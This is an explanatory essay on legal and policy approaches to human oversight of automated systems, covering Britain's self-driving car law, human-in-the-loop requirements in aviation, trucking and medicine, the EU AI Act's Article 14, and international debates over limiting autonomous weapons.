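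McGee and Vasquez were both legally responsible for watching the road. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person can sit behind the wheel of a moving car without that duty. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally, on specified kinds of road, without anyone monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than the average-driver benchmark Waymo uses for its taxis.

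Each authorised car must have a company behind it, called the authorised self-driving entity, which is generally responsible for how the car drives itself. The person who could take the wheel is the "user-in-charge". The Act divides the duties between them:

| Situation | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The company |
| The car is uninsured, or a child isn't wearing a seat belt | The user-in-charge |
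| The car asks the person to take over and gives enough time | The user-in-charge, once that time runs out |
| The person fails to take over, and the car must deal with that safely | The company, for designing a car that can |
| The car makes a journey with no user-in-charge | A licensed operator, for overseeing the journey |

Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the company can't go to prison for dangerous driving. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if it leads to a death or serious injury, and senior managers can be prosecuted too. Separate inspectors will investigate crashes to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to sue a software company.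 The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Under the scheme, there may be nobody to convict if an honest and careful company's car kills someone because of an unforeseeable fault. Parliament accepted that, but made sure somebody would still have to pay and fix the fault.

The Act wouldn't have excused either American driver. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed constant supervision, so neither could have been authorised, and the person at the wheel would have kept a driver's normal duties. The Act does, however, make it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without supervision.

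Most of the scheme is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, but it leaves much of the detail to regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Ministers brought forward a separate permit scheme so that companies could apply to pilot taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. A permit differs from authorisation, so these pilots won't show how well the full division of duties works.

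### What armies could copy

An army could borrow much of this. It could name an organisation that answers for each autonomous weapon's performance, must report wrongful attacks, and can withdraw every copy when it finds a fault. Commanders would answer for where and when they used the weapon, and for ignoring its known limits, but not for defects the developer hid from them. Concealing bad test results could be a crime. A government could also promise to compensate civilians without making them prove anyone was at fault.

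Other parts of the scheme would be much harder to reproduce. A British regulator is independent of the car company, but a government at war would be judging a weapon it had bought and wanted to keep using. The evidence may be secret or lie in enemy territory. A foreign victim usually can't vote the government out, and American law blocks most lawsuits over combat, including many against the companies that make the weapons. There is also no accepted wartime equivalent of the "careful and competent driver" standard, since people disagree about how much civilian harm a given attack would justify.

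The British scheme is also designed for accidents. A car company doesn't want its cars to hit anyone, but a commander might choose an unreliable weapon because he doesn't care whom it kills, and then blame the software. Armies would still need criminal law to deal with such a commander, and prosecutors would need records of what he knew about the weapon when he deployed it.

Having a human make the decision doesn't guarantee accountability. The captain of the USS Vincennes clearly authorised the launch that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the Navy prosecuted nobody. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the American government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

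## Rules that require a human, and rules that set other limits

Lawmakers can require a person to take part in an autonomous system's operation. They can also limit the system by restricting where it operates, for how long and on what targets, or by requiring evidence that it is safe. Most laws do both. A rule that requires a person is easier to write and to explain to voters, but it often doesn't specify what the person must do.

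### Naming the job

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price count more than 40 American government policies that require some human involvement in decisions made with algorithms. They think regulators often add the human carelessly, in ways that make both the person and the machine likely to fail.

They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to a system because people handle unusual cases better than machines, hoping to get the strengths of both, but overlook the problems that the combination creates. For example, a radiologist working with an AI may be misled by its wrong suggestion or overrule its correct answer.

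Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine jobs that a law might want the person to do. Each job requires something different, as the right-hand column suggests:

| Job | What the person is there for | What the person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors and bias, or adapt a decision to the situation | Independent evidence and time |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | Practice at doing the task by hand |
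| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | An understanding of how it came about |
| Dignitary | To make sure a human has considered the individual affected | Time to consider that individual |
| Accountability | To answer for the outcome | Real power over the outcome |
| Stand-in | To represent human values, or show that someone has acted | Some understanding of those values |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
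| "Warm body" | To keep a human in employment | A job |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | Skill at explaining it |

These jobs can conflict. Someone meant to slow down a drone's attacks should take a long time over each one, while someone who takes over when a car's software fails must be quick. If a law requires only that a human be involved, a company can comply by hiring someone who has the authority to refuse but lacks the time and information to judge when they should.

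Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust machines. Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. But they all recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines, as governments have done with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

A law can also encourage a human role without requiring one. Under a 2016 American law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption makes sense if doctors do review the advice, but if they mostly accept it without reviewing it, the exemption removes the regulator's check and puts very little in its place.

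### The second pilot

American airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, however much of the flying the computers do, and European rules require two on large passenger aircraft. The second pilot does several of the jobs in the table: catching the other's mistakes, sharing the work in an emergency, and landing the aircraft if the other pilot collapses.

The required number of crew has changed before. From the late 1940s, American rules required a flight engineer as well as the pilots on aircraft weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In the 1960s regulators replaced the weight limit with a test of crew workload, which a better cockpit could meet with fewer people. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners without an engineer.

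Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, which reported in 2025 that nobody could yet show it to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls in today's cockpits. The difficulties included detecting when the lone pilot is incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken. Even an awake colleague needs time to help. The captain of Air France flight 447 was on his rest break when the autopilot disconnected. He got back to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after that.

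As Crootof and colleagues recommend, the study examined what the second pilot does and whether anything else could do it. A smaller crew may still be safe even though it hasn't been shown to be. But flying with two pilots is already extremely safe, so the main cost of waiting for better evidence is an extra salary. The same caution about driverless cars has a more serious downside, because the human drivers they would replace kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

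The two-pilot rule is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can count the people in the cockpit. Checking that they are doing their jobs is much harder. In January 2024, a Batik Air flight in Indonesia with 153 passengers aboard complied with the rule throughout, but both pilots fell asleep for about 28 minutes. The aircraft drifted off course but landed safely.

### A driver in the cab, or a permit

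California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, supported the bills, citing safety and jobs. Boston city councillors proposed a similar requirement for driverless cars in 2025.

Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, and requiring a human operator serves it. The safety argument is harder to judge. A loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and does far more damage than a taxi, and driverless trucks have a much shorter record than Waymo's cars. Those are good reasons to keep someone in the cab while the company collects evidence, but weaker reasons to require an operator permanently, because an operator with almost nothing to do will tend to stop watching the road, as Uber's did in Tempe.

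The alternative to requiring a human is a permit that depends on evidence. California already makes companies test autonomous vehicles with a driver, then without one, before carrying the public. In April 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed extending this process to heavy trucks, with a minimum of 500,000 miles of testing.

By the rule of thumb for software testing, 500,000 miles without a death would show only that the trucks kill no more than about one person per 167,000 miles. The average American rate is about 550 times lower. The mileage can expose common faults, but the company needs other evidence about rare ones. A safety case is meant to provide this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The evidence might include simulations, an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails, and proof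 that the truck can reach the roadside by itself.

A safety case can be wrong, and the company has an interest in its conclusion, so a permit is only as reliable as the regulator's review of that case. In 2025 Texas passed a less demanding permit law, which requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles but largely lets them vouch for their own compliance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is stricter because it holds a car to the standard of a careful and competent driver.

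Sometimes the person in the cab has no role in driving. In May 2025, Aurora began running trucks in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer there at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, but said the observer would not drive and that the truck didn't need one to operate safely. An observer who isn't supposed to touch the controls may reassure other drivers but doesn't make the truck safer.

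### When a doctor must decide

American rules require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, which is one reason a radiologist still works alongside the AI scan reader. Some newer laws apply specifically to AI. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to help assess whether a treatment is medically necessary. A physician or another qualified professional must make any decision to deny, delay or reduce treatment on those grounds, but the insurer can still approve it automatically.

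This asymmetry is sensible. If a machine wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer usually loses some money, but a wrong refusal can leave a patient seriously ill. In the veto formula, W is large for refusals and small for approvals, so a human check is worth much more on refusals. The check also gives the patient a person to argue with, which is closer to the dignitary job.

But a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that the doctor reviewed the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process. If the figure is right, the doctors could hardly have read any of the files. A law that requires a doctor's decision therefore also needs to specify what the doctor must look at. The California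 law partly does this by requiring a review of the patient's own circumstances.

Utah is trying something different. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), Becker's Hospital Review describes a state-approved trial that began on October 5, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Human involvement declines in stages:

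| Prescriptions | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Only the opening stage puts a human in the loop. A review afterwards is meant to measure the error rate. It can lead the company to correct the AI or contact a patient, but it can't stop the original prescription.

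If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the AI errs less than about 3% of the time. If they find none in the first 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%. But an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500, so finding no errors would be weak evidence that a system can safely prescribe heart drugs.

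It matters less here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Someone who gets the wrong cream may have a rash and untreated acne. So the limited list of drugs probably does more for safety than the physician does, especially after the opening stage. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A mistake there could be more serious, but those patients already have a prescription from a clinician.

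### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for sorting emergency patients by urgency, so it would probably cover software that allocates ventilators. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing one must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

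- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

A separate article requires organisations using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

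None of this requires a human to approve each act. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, how autonomous the system is, and where people use it. Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows some exceptions for police and border control.

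The list is much better than a bare demand for a human, since it covers most of what a person needs to catch a machine's mistakes. But it only covers what an overseer is able to do, not whether they catch mistakes in practice. An overseer can know about automation bias and still be affected by it, as the physicians with 20 hours of AI training were. The Article doesn't set a minimum share of planted errors that an overseer has to catch, so a developer could meet it by providing good instructions and a stop button, even if nobody presses the button in time. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an "anti-example" of how to regulate such systems.

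The Act also leaves out several of the eight cases. It excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft and road vehicles to other European laws.

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

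### The wording in Geneva

Governments have found it much harder to agree on rules for weapons. Before their November conference in Geneva, most of the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons wanted to start negotiating binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

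The campaign Stop Killer Robots has given different counts of support for a binding agreement. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites its total of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that during the conference the campaign counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Opponents were a small minority on either count, but the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

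The countries arrived with different proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on a binding agreement, and the chair proposed completing one within two years. The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating first and deciding later whether the result would be binding.

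The United States and Russia argued that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. Those laws do apply, and they prohibit using any weapon among civilians if it can't distinguish them from soldiers, whether or not a computer controls it. But they don't specify how long a drone may search for a target or how large an area it may cover. Two armies could both claim to comply even if one let its drones search for five minutes and the other for five days.

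Løvold, who works for the campaign group Lex International, describes how the text shrank over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the main parts of the plan to negotiate a protocol. By Friday afternoon they were discussing a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions, and by half past three both were gone.

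A group of government experts now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and only then will countries decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the glass was half full or half empty, according to ABC News. The result has some value because it keeps all the major military powers in the talks, but it also lets any of them block a treaty in 2028, as they did this year. Løvold thinks governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The treaty against anti-personnel mines came about that way, after talks under the same convention produced only weaker limits.

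GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from last December, provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of parts that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The word "can" makes this description about as broad as the American definition.

### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross has a more detailed proposal that doesn't depend on a human approving every attack. ICRC (2026) calls for two prohibitions. One covers weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The other covers weapons designed or used to target people directly. For the remaining autonomous weapons, it proposes restrictions:

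- on the type of target, for example to objects that are military by their nature
- on how long the weapon operates, over how large an area, and at what scale
- on the situation, allowing its use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on supervision, so that people can intervene and switch it off in time

An earlier version, ICRC (2022), explains that the limits on time, area and scale partly serve to enable human judgment about a specific attack. They would keep a commander from launching a drone on a day-long search, so that the decision to launch still determines most of what happens.

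It gives clear answers about some weapons that were hard to classify when the test was whether a human decided. The Ukrainian drones that reportedly attacked everything in an area would be illegal, because they targeted people. So would the Russian drone sent against a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, since petrol stations aren't military by nature and civilians were sheltering nearby. A ship's gun firing at missiles out at sea would be allowed if its crew could shut it off.

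The gun is harder to classify when it fires at a crewed aircraft, because the target is an object with a person inside. The proposal would presumably permit this, since tanks and warships have crews too and it would otherwise ban most anti-vehicle weapons. Someone who objects to machines choosing whom to kill might find this distinction between objects and people odd, since the tank's crew die too. The distinction makes more sense as a way to protect civilians, because a machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian. A machine attacking a tank also has to recognise surrender less often, though crews sometimes climb out and raise their hands.

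The ban on civilian objects might rule out most of the places where armies want to use these drones, since Ukraine's front line runs through towns and farmland. That would benefit civilians, but it is also a reason to expect armies to resist the ban.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, supports prohibitions much like those of the Red Cross. He would ban weapons that target people "by design or in practice". The words "in practice" would cover a drone that an army calls an anti-vehicle weapon but sends after people on motorcycles.

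### The Senate's provisions

American lawmakers may also set limits. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

The draft keeps the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Kelly's proposals include a similar idea. The draft doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it goes further than the current policy in describing what the human needs. Weapons would have to allow supervision, give the people controlling them enough data,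 include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected their targets.

The committee also wants realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. That is the right requirement, but the testing office that would enforce it faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Perhaps the most useful provision is a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units also reported the errors that operators caught in time, which accident reports leave out, the Pentagon could begin to estimate how often a human check works. Units might not report honestly if a near miss could end someone's career. Aviation regulators address this by offering some protection to pilots who report their own errors.

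The draft prohibits anyone from using autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so software could still shape the options a president sees.

### Certifying the weapon before use

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the demand for meaningful human control puts the person in the wrong place. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues for "meaningful human certification" instead.

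She supports this with two disasters in which people were fully in control. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two friendly Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but intelligence officers had supplied the wrong coordinates.

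Cummings draws different lessons from the two incidents. The F-15 pilots faced a moving, uncertain target under time pressure. People make mistakes in those conditions, but when she was writing, machines would have made more. The embassy was a fixed target that a team had selected in advance. The pilot could not easily have discovered the mistake at the moment of release, so a human check mattered earlier, when officials approved the target.

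Under her proposal, a senior person first certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. Engineers and the military then have to show by rigorous testing that the weapon can find and attack such a target better than people can in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard when it attacks fixed, well-mapped targets. Weapons that use learned models to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019. If they ever do, she thinks armies will be obliged to use them.

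AI has become much better at recognising objects since then, so her examples of a program failing to recognise an overturned school bus are out of date. Her testing standard is still relevant because it remains hard to predict how a learned model will behave in untested conditions.

The embassy case is a problem for her argument because the human certification of the target failed. She accepts this but says that the line of accountability was clear. The aftermath partly supports her, since the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, which is more discipline than followed when the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Still, certification moves the human error to an earlier stage, where people have more time to find it but a single mistake could send many weapons to the wrong place.

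She also wants to end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. That protection gives the company that knows most about a weapon's faults less reason to disclose them.

Certification would satisfy someone who wants fewer wrongful deaths, but Asaro and Heyns would still object if the certified target was a type of person and the weapon chose the individuals. They would have less to object to if a commander certified a particular building, because a human would have considered that attack.

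### The case for a simple line

All these alternatives require somebody to judge whether a weapon is good enough, or whether an area is small enough. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for decades, thinks that such arguments would go on forever while armies built the weapons. He makes the case for a plain ban on machine decisions to kill in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*. It runs roughly as follows:

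1. Autonomous weapons drive an arms race between nuclear-armed countries, and could start or escalate a war faster than people can stop it.
2. Governments can prevent this only by agreeing on a limit that everybody can recognise.
3. Most people already think that machines should not decide to kill.
4. So governments should ban those decisions, even if some autonomous weapons would do less harm than the weapons they replaced.

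Gubrud grants that an intelligent weapon might sometimes spare civilians, but he argues that comparing single weapons wrongly assumes everything else will stay the same. If one country's drones react in milliseconds, its rivals will feel they need equally fast ones. Two such networks, designed in secret by hostile teams, could then react to each other in ways that neither side expected. By the time an officer who suspects a false alarm has sorted it out, the machines may already be fighting. People stopped several Cold War alarms from escalating, and Gubrud doubts that they would get the chance in a war at machine speed.

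This argument doesn't need a deep moral difference between a death that a soldier chose and one that a machine chose. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about poison gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. The point also applies to nuclear weapons. The smallest American nuclear warhead of the Cold War could explode with the force of as little as 10 tons of TNT, slightly less than the largest conventional bomb the United States has dropped in Afghanistan. It would be hard to show that killing people with the warhead wrongs them more than killing them with the bomb. Yet a president who used the warhead would have broken a restraint that has lasted since 1945, and nobody could be sure where the next limit was.

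So a line can be a good rule even if it is partly arbitrary, as long as people can see it and its benefits outweigh what it wrongly forbids. For example, suppose armies propose 100 autonomous weapons, of which 20 would do less harm than soldiers and 80 would do more. Reviewers who judge correctly 90% of the time would approve 18 good weapons and 8 bad ones. A complete ban would be better only if each bad weapon added more than 2.25 times as much harm as a good one prevented. If the reviewers were right only 70% of the time, perhaps because they worked for the army that wanted the weapons, they would approve 14 good weapons and 24 bad ones. The ban would then be better even if each bad weapon added only 0.6 times as much harm as a good one prevented.

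The comparison assumes that countries obey the ban, and it leaves out the arms race, which was Gubrud's main concern. But it explains why someone could consistently favour permits for taxis and a ban for weapons, since an independent regulator with millions of miles of crash data will judge more accurately than a defence ministry in wartime. Gubrud's argument also gives no reason to require a human for a defibrillator or a reactor shutdown, because nobody is in an arms race over those.

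Gubrud's line is less clear than he hopes. Automatic guns have defended ships for decades, and a ban would either remove them or need an exception. An exception for firing at missiles would be clear enough, since missiles carry nobody. Homing missiles are harder to classify. Gubrud complains that the Pentagon called its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile "semi-autonomous", although it picks out enemy ships over a wide area by itself. If the Pentagon can relabel a weapon like that, an adversary can too.

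If the reports of drones choosing targets in Ukraine are right, armies have also crossed the line already. A ban could still be useful, since armies had used mines and gas for years before governments banned them. But restoring a limit that countries have broken is harder than maintaining one they have kept, and even a successful ban can weaken. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. Countries are most tempted to abandon a weapons ban when they expect to fight, which is when Gubrud would most want them to keep it.

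### Checking that countries comply

An inspector can count pilots, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether a human has to approve its attacks. A software update could make a human-controlled drone autonomous without changing the aircraft or its camera. Soldiers can take captured drones apart, but they might not find the autonomous software, because an army could install it only shortly before a mission or make it erase itself.

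Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann suggest cryptographic proof that an accountable human was in control. Each weapon could, for example, record what its operator saw and ordered. A computer would turn the record into a short code, called a hash, and the army would promptly deposit the code with an international body. The code doesn't reveal the record's contents, so military secrets would stay protected. If another country later complained about an attack, the army would hand over only that record, and inspectors would recalculate the code. If even a single frame of the video had been changed, the new code wouldn't match the deposited one.

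This would prevent an army from inventing a human decision after the fact, but it wouldn't prove that the decision was real. A program could press the "approve" button, or a bored operator could press it 500 times an hour. The records would include the timing, so an operator who approved every target within a second would look suspicious. An army could also leave some attacks out of the records. Inspectors would then have to show whose drone made an attack, which is difficult when both sides fly similar models.

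The Red Cross limits partly share this problem, because a time limit is also just a line of software. But outsiders can sometimes see when these limits are broken. If a drone designed to attack radars repeatedly hits people in a market, the victims and the wreckage are evidence, although the army might claim that an operator chose the target. A drone with a small battery can't search for a day, whatever its software allows. Limits on fuel or range are therefore easier to inspect than limits set in software, and inspectors could measure them before a war starts.
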